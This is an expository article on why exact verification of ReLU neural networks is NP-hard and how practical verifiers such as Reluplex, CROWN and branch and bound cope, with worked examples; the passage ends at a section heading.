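# The NP-hardness of neural network verification and the limits of provable AI safety

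## The verification problem and the proof that it is NP-complete

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove how the trained network will behave on every input in some range. The properties to be proved are usually modest. An engineer might want to know that small changes to a photograph never change the label an image classifier gives it, or that a collision-avoidance system never reports the way clear when another aircraft is flying straight at it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties like these is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for solving NP-complete problems that stays fast on every case as the cases grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

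The theorem is in an appendix. The body of the paper presents an algorithm, also named Reluplex, for verifying neural networks despite the problem's hardness. The theorem now also appears in arguments about AI safety, because some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on proofs about neural networks. Whether it weakens those proposals depends on exactly what it covers and what "hard" means in it.

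### ReLU networks and what it means to verify one

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, apply max(0, z), where z is the total. A hidden unit is called active if z is positive, when it passes z on unchanged, and inactive if z is negative, when it outputs 0. The output units pass on their totals unchanged. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and constants.

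Even a very small network can be hard to read. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives two examples with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which always equals the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same shape and less convenient weights:

0.24 · ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

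Bollig evaluates the network at three points. Inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, inputs 4 and 9 give 9.026, and inputs 4 and 93 give 92.79, so the network seems to approximate the maximum of its inputs. Suppose an engineer needs the output to stay less than 0.1 above the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 100. All three points meet this requirement, but inputs 10 and 0 violate it with an output of 10.853. At those inputs, the middle unit's total has dropped to −1, so the unit outputs 0 and the network no longer approximates the maximum.

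A verification problem, like this toy case, consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. The task is to decide whether every allowed input produces an output that meets the condition. An allowed input whose output breaks the condition is a counterexample. In the version that Katz and colleagues study, one list of linear inequalities (weighted sums compared with constants) describes the allowed inputs, and a second list describes the outputs that count as failures. An input is a counterexample if it satisfies every inequality on the first list and its output satisfies every inequality on the second.

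Their own illustration comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in a prototype that used 45 ReLU networks with 300 hidden units each. Every network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the lowest score wins. One of the properties concerns an intruder dead ahead. The allowed inputs are these:

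- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- a bearing within 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead
- an intruder heading at least 3.10 radians away from the aircraft's own, where π would be exactly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder

At those speeds the two close the gap in under a second. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so a counterexample is any point in this box where the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than each of the other four. The box holds infinitely many points. Earlier certification work for the system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these cannot prove that no faulty input exists.

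### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a verification problem and answers "safe", "unsafe" or, in some designs, "unknown". It is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe". Either property is of little use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. In practice, a complete verifier is meant to be sound as well, and an incomplete verifier is a sound one that may answer "unknown", usually because this makes it faster.

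A verifier with both properties would be easy to build if running time didn't matter. Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once the verifier assumes a state for every ReLU, each unit outputs either a weighted sum or zero, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, the task of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. The verifier can therefore check every pattern of active and inactive units, and if none yields a counterexample, the network is safe. Katz and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that the rules of their algorithm are complete. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check. The theorem concerns whether some cleverer method could avoid this exponential growth on every network.

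### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of computing steps grows with the length of its description. For verification, that length is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the weights, the constants and the inequalities. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. For a length of 300, the cube is 27 million steps, which a modern computer can finish quickly, but no computer could finish 2³⁰⁰ steps. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time.

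NP is the class of questions whose yes-answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone who has such a list can confirm that it is correct by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

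A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, theorists usually start with a problem already known to be NP-hard and give a polynomial-time procedure, called a reduction, that turns each case of the known problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the known one quickly. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way, and either all of them have polynomial-time methods, in which case P = NP, or none does.

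Whether P = NP remains an open question. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and they quote the theorist Scott Aaronson's feeling that a proof of this is "not far". Computational Complexity tells readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. For now, the claim that no polynomial-time verification method exists must include the condition "unless P = NP".

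Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a network has a counterexample. An engineer usually wants to know the reverse, whether the network is safe. That question belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose *no*-answers have short, quickly checked evidence. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) both state that certifying that every allowed input is safe is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in coNP. The distinction doesn't affect running time, because a program that answers one question can answer the other by flipping the result.

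Proving that a network is unsafe usually takes much less evidence than proving that it is safe. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, five numbers that produce an unsafe output are enough, and anyone can check them by running the network. No single input can prove that a network is safe. Safety can always be proved by checking every pattern of active and inactive units, but that proof can be exponentially long. If every safe network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, a coNP-complete problem would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. If they are right, no proof system provides short, quickly checkable proofs for all safe networks, although particular networks, such as one whose output weights are all zero, may still have them.

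The asymmetry appears in practice. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) observe in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that an error reported by a verifier is easy to confirm, but a report that no error exists is not.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

The old problem in the reduction is 3SAT. A case of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with three clauses, here with the variables renamed:

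(a or b or c), (not a or b or not c), (not b or c or d)

The recipe in Katz and colleagues builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, which needs no ReLU at all. A clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause unit gives 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU's input is 0 or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause unit gives exactly 1. The construction needs ReLUs to cap each clause's output at 1. The last step adds up the clause outputs and compares the sum with the number of clauses, and without the cap a clause with two true literals could make up for one with none.

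If a and c are true and b and d are false, the first clause has two true literals and gives 1, the second has none and gives 0, and the third gives 1. The sum is 2, one short of the required 3. If c is changed to false, each clause has exactly one true literal, so the sum is 3 and the formula is satisfied. The property to verify is that the sum always stays below the number of clauses. A counterexample is an assignment that satisfies the formula, so the network is safe exactly when no such assignment exists.

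So far the construction works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts real numbers. The clauses (x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x), for example, cannot both be true. Yet at x = ½ the literals in the first clause add up to 1½, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause unit gives 1. The second clause has three literals worth 1 − ½ each, so its unit also gives 1. The sum is 2, which is the number of clauses, so the network has a "counterexample" that matches no true/false assignment. The same happens for any x from ⅓ to ⅔.

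Restricting the allowed inputs does not help directly. If 0 and 1 both satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so does everything between them. The way out is to let the network itself detect the intermediate values, with one extra unit for each variable:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

Here ε is a fixed positive number below ½, and this unit's output must equal ε. At x = 0 the first term is ε and the second is 0. At x = 1 the first is 0 and the second is ε. As x increases from 0, the first term shrinks, reaching 0 at x = ε. The second term stays at 0 until x passes 1 − ε, then grows, reaching ε only at x = 1. The output is therefore less than ε everywhere between 0 and 1. (Outside that range it is always greater than ε, so the inputs don't need to be bounded.) In the two-clause example, x = ½ now fails because its extra unit outputs 0. The values 0 and 1 pass that test, but each leaves one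 clause unit at 0, so the sum is 1. No input meets all the requirements, as expected for a contradiction.

In general, a formula is satisfiable exactly when some input to the network meets all the requirements. If an assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as zeros and ones makes every extra unit output ε and every clause unit output 1. Conversely, if an input meets all the requirements, the extra units force each variable to be exactly 0 or 1. Each clause unit can then contribute at most 1, so the sum can reach the number of clauses only if every clause is true. The network needs two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause, since all the other steps are weighted sums, so a computer can construct it quickly. A polynomial-time method that solved every verification problem would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time, and so would solve every other problem in NP in polynomial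 time too.

### The flaws in the original proof

The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues includes the extra unit but constrains its output too weakly. They allowed any output from 0 to ε and stated that this confines x to within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that it does not. For a small ε, the unit outputs 0 at x = 2ε, which the requirement permits. In fact, every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement, as a few values for ε = 0.1 show.

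| Input x | Output of the extra unit | Output between 0 and 0.1? | Output exactly 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.1 | yes | yes |

The published requirement excludes nothing, so x = ½ is still allowed in the two-clause example. Sälzer and Lange fix this with a small change. They set ε to ½, so that the unit computes the distance between x and ½, and require that distance to be exactly ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. They also note that Katz and colleagues corrected this half of the proof themselves in an extended version. There, the output must lie between ε/2 and ε, which keeps x within ε/2 of 0 or 1, and a small tolerance on the final sum allows for the inexact values. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses another unit, ε − x + ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is negative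 except within ε of the two ends.

The other half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP, and its flaw is easier to miss. Katz and colleagues argued that it is in NP because one can guess a counterexample, run the network on it, and check the inequalities. These steps take polynomial time in the length of the input, but the argument doesn't limit that length. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction might need far more digits than the description of the network. Sälzer and Lange point out that the extended version left this gap open.

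Their repair is to guess the state of each ReLU instead, using one bit per unit. For a unit marked active, the checker requires that its total z is at least 0 and its output equals z. For a unit marked inactive, it requires that z is at most 0 and the output is 0. Together with the inequalities for the allowed inputs and the failing outputs, these constraints form a linear program, which the checker solves in polynomial time. Any solution gives a counterexample, and if a counterexample exists, guessing the ReLU states on that input produces a linear program that has a solution.

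Bollig's second network is a small example. The three-bit guess "active, inactive, active" reduces the output to 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07. A linear program can then find inputs between 0 and 100 that agree with these three states and make the output at least 0.1 greater than both x₁ and x₂, such as x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.

The repair also justifies the original idea of using an input as the certificate, by supplying the missing argument that a short enough input always exists. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange derive from this that an unsafe network always has a counterexample of polynomial length.

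So the theorem stands. Sälzer and Lange wrote that there was "no reason to doubt" the claim of NP-completeness even in its flawed version, and their own proof covers both membership in NP and NP-hardness. Later work proves hardness in other ways. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), which deals with narrow networks, encodes a 3SAT assignment in the base-4 digits of a single input number and builds a network that can output 0 only if the formula is satisfiable.

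The repaired proof of membership in NP also shows that the difficulty lies in the states of the ReLUs. Only these have to be guessed, and the rest of the work takes polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, a computer can try every pattern of states, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is then solvable in polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

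## Which networks stay hard, and on what assumptions

A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs makes verification tractable, but networks for demanding tasks usually have many. Verification stays hard under nearly all of the following alternatives, although the proofs do not all depend on the same assumption. One alternative is to limit something else, such as the depth, the width or the number of inputs. Others are to accept an approximate answer, or to add a little random noise in the hope of disrupting the contrived networks that appear in hardness proofs.

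### Shallow and narrow networks

Sälzer and Lange fit the 3SAT construction into a network with one hidden layer and one output. The output adds up each variable's distance from ½, as in their repaired proof, and subtracts the output of each clause's ReLU, which is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one. With n variables and every input between 0 and 1, the distances add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The output therefore equals n/2 only if the inputs form a true/false assignment that satisfies every clause of the formula.

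Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are.

Another network with one hidden layer encodes a question about graphs. A graph is a set of vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges that run between the groups. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network with one input for each vertex and two ReLUs for each edge. For an edge between vertices i and j, these compute

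ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

and the network adds up the results. A triangle has three edges, so it needs six ReLUs, and the output is |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. Inputs of 0 and 1 stand for the two groups. At (1, 0, 0) the output is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the matching cut separates the first vertex from the other two and crosses two edges. No cut crosses all three edges, because two of the three vertices must be in the same group.

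The largest output for inputs between 0 and 1 is 2, the size of the triangle's largest cut. Intermediate values can't raise it, because if one input moves while the others stay fixed, the output is a sum of V-shaped functions, which is largest at one end of the range. Each input in turn can therefore move to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. The same argument works for every graph, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below k could also decide quickly whether a graph has a cut of size at least k.

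Verification can stay hard for narrow networks if they are deep. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer. The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine and stores the machine's memory in the base-4 digits of the network's inputs, using only the digits 1 and 3. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits, so they don't represent any memory. One of the four values passed between layers is therefore a flag that is set as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and stays set.

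The same paper studies a network of width 4 that runs repeatedly on its own output, much as a controller acts repeatedly on a changing system. The problem is to decide whether some allowed starting point leads into a given region within T steps. If the length of the problem's description grows in proportion to T, the problem is NP-complete. If the description gives T in binary, which can express a very large number in few digits, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains problems outside P. With no limit on the number of steps, no program can solve the problem in every case. The last two versions are therefore hard whether or not P = NP.

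### Approximate answers

An engineer may not need the exact answer. If they know a network's largest output to within a factor of 2, for example, they can allow for the error with a safety margin.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave an early result against this idea in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They studied the smallest change to an input that alters the network's label, measuring a change by the sum of the absolute changes to the input's values. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate this smallest change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. This factor is only about 14 for a million neurons, so the theorem does not rule out cruder estimates.

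Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's largest output to within any factor at all is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

A change to the graph network shows how this can happen. The original network is easy to approximate because every graph has a cut that crosses at least half of its edges, so the largest output always lies between half the number of edges and the full number. The modified network subtracts k − 1 from this output and passes the result through one more ReLU. If no cut crosses at least k edges, the original output never exceeds k − 1, so the new output is 0. If such a cut exists, the new output reaches at least 1. For the triangle, the new maximum is 1 when k = 2 and 0 when k = 3. Even an estimate within a factor of a million must be 0 in one case and positive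 in the other, so we could use it to decide whether such a cut exists. This example uses a second hidden layer, but Froese and colleagues' proof does not.

### Few inputs

The 3SAT construction needs one input for each variable, so it doesn't apply to networks with only a handful of inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For these networks, a verifier has far fewer cases to check than there are conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line. Fifty such units have 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10¹⁵, but 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, each with a single pattern.

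In general, n units divide a space of d inputs into roughly nᵈ regions at most, and each further hidden layer can split every region into roughly nᵈ more. Within a region the network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant, so linear programs can check it quickly. Froese and colleagues show that a verifier can list and check all the regions in time nʰᵈ multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the description, where h is the number of hidden layers. (They write the exponent as (ℓ − 1)d, since their ℓ also counts the output layer.)

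If h and d are both fixed, nʰᵈ is a polynomial and verification is tractable in theory, but in practice the exponent can be very large. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units and five inputs, which gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is only an upper limit, and far smaller than the 10⁹⁰ patterns of the network's 300 ReLUs, but a verifier could not list that many regions. Fixing d alone is not enough even in theory. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard with a single input if the depth is unlimited.

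Parameterized complexity, the branch of theory that deals with such limits, distinguishes running times like nᵈ, where d is an exponent on the problem size n, from running times like 2ᵈ · n², where d appears only in a separate factor. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, the first is 10³⁰ and the second is about a billion. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some method solves it in a running time of the second kind, with any function of d in place of 2ᵈ and any fixed power of n in place of n².

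Verification is probably not in FPT when parameterized by the number of inputs, d. Theorists classify such problems using a hierarchy of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. A typical W[1]-hard problem is finding a clique of size k, meaning k vertices that are all joined to one another. Froese and colleagues prove that verification with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard (W[ℓ − 1]-hard in their notation). Deeper networks reach higher classes because their layers can evaluate formulas with more alternating rounds of "and" and "or".

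Their proof for one hidden layer turns a clique problem into a network with only k inputs. The vertices have k colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. Every vertex gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. With three colours, the red vertices might get 1 and 2, the blue ones 4 and 8, and the green ones 13 and 21. Each colour has one input, which selects a vertex by taking that vertex's number. For each number, three ReLUs produce a narrow spike of height 1 at that number. For each edge, three more produce a spike where two inputs add up to the sum of the edge's numbers. An edge between 2 and 8 gives a spike at 10, and no other red and blue pair adds up to 10.

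If the graph contains the required clique, the right inputs reach the top of three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, and the output is 6. Otherwise the output never exceeds 5. A larger graph adds ReLUs but no inputs, so a verifier that runs in FPT time would also solve the clique problem in FPT time.

### Random noise

The weights in these constructions are precisely aligned in a way that training is very unlikely to produce by chance, and small random errors might remove the hardness. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on some contrived cases. Spielman and Teng (2004) explained its good performance in practice by averaging its running time over small random changes to each case, an approach called smoothed analysis.

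Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to verification. An adversary chooses a base network, with weights and constants between −1 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, then shifts each of them independently. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every base network, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time program using random numbers can answer with at least a two-thirds chance of being right in every case. It contains P, so the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP is at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

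The proof relies on a wide gap between satisfiable formulas and formulas for which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs for each clause, plus one that has no effect before the noise is added, and its largest output is one third of the most clauses that any assignment makes true. With 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 for a satisfiable formula and at most 1,800 otherwise. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 1,900, so the noise must move the maximum by about 100 to change the answer. By Soltanalian's bounds, the noise moves the output by at most about 54 on average, and the chance that it changes the answer is below e⁻⁷⁵⁰.

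The theorem covers only worst-case base networks, since an adversary still chooses the network to which the noise is added. It gives no reason to think typical trained networks are hard to verify. Much stronger noise could also close the gap the proof depends on, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast verifier for that case.

### Other architectures

Switching to another kind of network does not generally make verification easy. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, it is not known whether any program can always verify a network exactly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* therefore allows a small tolerance in the output condition, and proves that this version is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid and most other common functions. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) covers quantised networks, which store each number in a few bits.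 It shows that verifying their exact bit-level behaviour can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. For networks that classify whole graphs, *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2023) proves that no program can verify every case if the graphs may be of any size. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) reaches a similar result for idealised transformers, the architecture behind language models, with inputs of any length. Fixed-precision arithmetic makes this problem solvable in principle, but it can still be NEXP-hard.

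### Questions with fast answers

The output of an input-convex network is a convex function of its inputs. A ReLU network has this property if no weight after the first hidden layer is negative, as in the original graph network. A single linear program can find the minimum of such a function, so a verifier can quickly decide whether the output ever falls below a threshold. Deciding whether the output ever rises above a threshold is still NP-hard, because for the graph network this amounts to finding the largest cut.

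Froese and colleagues find a similar contrast for the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the inputs that causes it. If the size of an input change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, the constant of an input-convex network takes polynomial time to compute. If the size is the largest of those absolute changes, they prove that computing the constant is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. For the graph network, the constant under the sum is the largest number of edges that meet at one vertex, which is easy to count, and the constant under the maximum is twice the size of the largest cut. For the triangle, the two constants are 2 and 4.

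### Which assumptions still stand

A hardness proof is evidence against fast verifiers only to the extent that the problem it reduces from is hard, and the results above use four assumptions about this hardness.

| Conclusion | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time verifier for all shallow or all narrow networks, and no polynomial-time approximation of the largest output | P ≠ NP | open |
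| No verifier with polynomial expected time for every base network under slight noise | NP is not contained in BPP | open |
| No verifier with a running time of the FPT kind in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |
| Listing the regions is essentially optimal | Exponential Time Hypothesis | false |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every method for 3SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. If ETH is true, no method finds cliques of size k much faster than trying all groups of k vertices. Froese and colleagues concluded from this limit that, for a fixed depth, every verifier needs a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the input dimension d. The exponent grows at the same rate for a verifier that lists all the network's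 linear regions.

They dated their paper September 3, 2026, and AI models refuted the hypothesis the following month. OpenAI announced its model's proof on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second proof, which an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean version has a slightly weaker time bound, but Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) confirms that this bound also refutes the hypothesis. By late November there was a simpler refutation, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

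Both companies' papers give a running time of 2 raised to a constant times n · (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) approaches 0 as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still ½ for 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables.

The new methods have no practical use because no computer could store a formula large enough for them to help. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the best version of its method amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. In *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Voss (2026) gives a threshold of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables for Anthropic's method.

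The argument given for the claim that listing the regions is essentially optimal no longer holds, though the claim may still be true. The faster 3SAT method doesn't automatically give a faster verifier. Any verification problem can be translated into 3SAT, but the formula needs many extra variables to describe the network's arithmetic, and these can cancel the speedup.

The W-hardness proofs don't use the hypothesis, so they still stand. They rule out fixed-parameter tractable verifiers if FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], which in turn implies P ≠ NP, but both could still be true without it. The new 3SAT algorithms are far slower than a polynomial-time algorithm would be.

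The refutation does weaken one common argument for such conjectures, that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that gives this argument for both P ≠ NP and the 3SUM conjecture. The 3SUM conjecture, which concerned the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, was also refuted in October 2026. For P ≠ NP, the draft adds a reason its author found more convincing, that if a single NP-complete problem were in P, all of NP would be too. The author regretted that there was no comparable theorem for 3SUM.

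## How verifiers work in spite of the hardness

Unless P = NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks, but a particular trained network may still be easy. Verifiers take advantage of this by ruling out whole groups of ReLU patterns at once instead of checking them one by one. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − ½)

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and an engineer wants to prove that h(x) never exceeds 0.6. The claim is true because h(x) stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Below, A stands for ReLU(x) and B for ReLU(x − ½).

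### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a trial value, a lower bound and an upper bound. When a value falls outside its bounds, simplex changes it and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when it finds a value that no adjustment can bring within its bounds, which proves that there is no solution.

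A ReLU is not linear, so Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, gives each one two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect the inputs to the previous layer and the outputs to the next. The search may temporarily violate the rule that the output equals max(0, input), and Reluplex later repairs the violation by changing one of the two variables.

For h, Reluplex would look for an input that gives an output of at least 0.6. One possible run starts at x = 0, where A and B both output 0. To bring the network's output up to 0.6, Reluplex raises A's output to 0.6. A's output no longer matches its total, so Reluplex raises the total, and x with it, to 0.6. Now B's total is 0.1 while its output is still 0. Correcting B's output to 0.1 forces A's output up to 0.8, which breaks the rule for A again.

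Such repairs can go on for a long time. In the 2017 implementation, Reluplex splits on a ReLU once it has repaired that ReLU five times. It then searches two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds during the search, and for h this makes a split unnecessary. B's output is never negative, so the network can output at least 0.6 only if A does. A is therefore active and x is at least 0.6. B's total is then at least 0.1, so B is active too, and A must output at least 0.8 to offset it. Repeating these steps raises A's minimum to 1.2, but A can't output more than 1, so there is no counterexample. On the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

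Katz et al. tested Reluplex on ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Property 1 requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other 4. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds (about four and a half days) and 1,522,384 splits. This is about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47.

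Reluplex also proved the property about an intruder directly ahead for all 42 networks tested, in under eight hours. Another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The fault lay in the property, since Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

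### Bounds and relaxations

Today's leading verifiers calculate a limit that the output cannot exceed for any allowed input. If the limit meets the requirement, the network is safe.

The simplest way to bound the output is to pass intervals through the network. A's total lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. B's total lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The network's output is largest if A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. No input produces both of these outputs, since A outputs 1 only at x = 1, where B outputs ½. Interval bounds lose the information that A and B depend on the same x.

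A relaxation keeps part of that information. It replaces each ReLU with looser constraints that still allow everything the ReLU can do. If a ReLU's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the triangle relaxation requires its output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, these three lines enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. For A, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. A linear program then finds that the relaxed network's largest output is 0.75, at x = ½, where the triangle lets A output 0.75 instead of ½. The limit is better but still above 0.6, so an incomplete verifier that stops here has to answer "unknown", although the network is safe.

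Linear programs become slow for large networks, so the CROWN family of methods uses a shortcut. It keeps one line above and one line below each ReLU and substitutes them backwards from the output to the input. For h, the line above A is again (x + 1)/2, and the line below B can be α(x − ½) for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting both gives

h(x) ≤ (½ − 2α)x + ½ + α

With α = 0 the limit is 1. With α = ¼ the x term disappears and the limit is 0.75, as good as the linear program's. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, which improves the limit in small steps and runs efficiently on graphics processors (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

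### Branch and bound

One split is enough to finish the proof for h. If A is inactive, x is at most 0, so both ReLUs and the network output 0. If A is active, its output is exactly x, and the relaxed network's largest output is ½. Both limits are below 0.6. The larger one is the true maximum, because h(½) = ½.

Branch and bound calculates a bound on the network's output, splits the problem into cases if the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each case, dropping a case as soon as its bound meets the requirement. At worst, it checks every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, so it is complete but can take exponential time. It never has to split on a stable ReLU, which is one whose bounds show that it stays active, or stays inactive, for all allowed inputs.

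The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with quickly computed bounds from α-CROWN, and its β-CROWN component includes the assumption made at each split in the bound calculation. For a network with few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of splitting on ReLUs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits input ranges for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

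### The convex relaxation barrier

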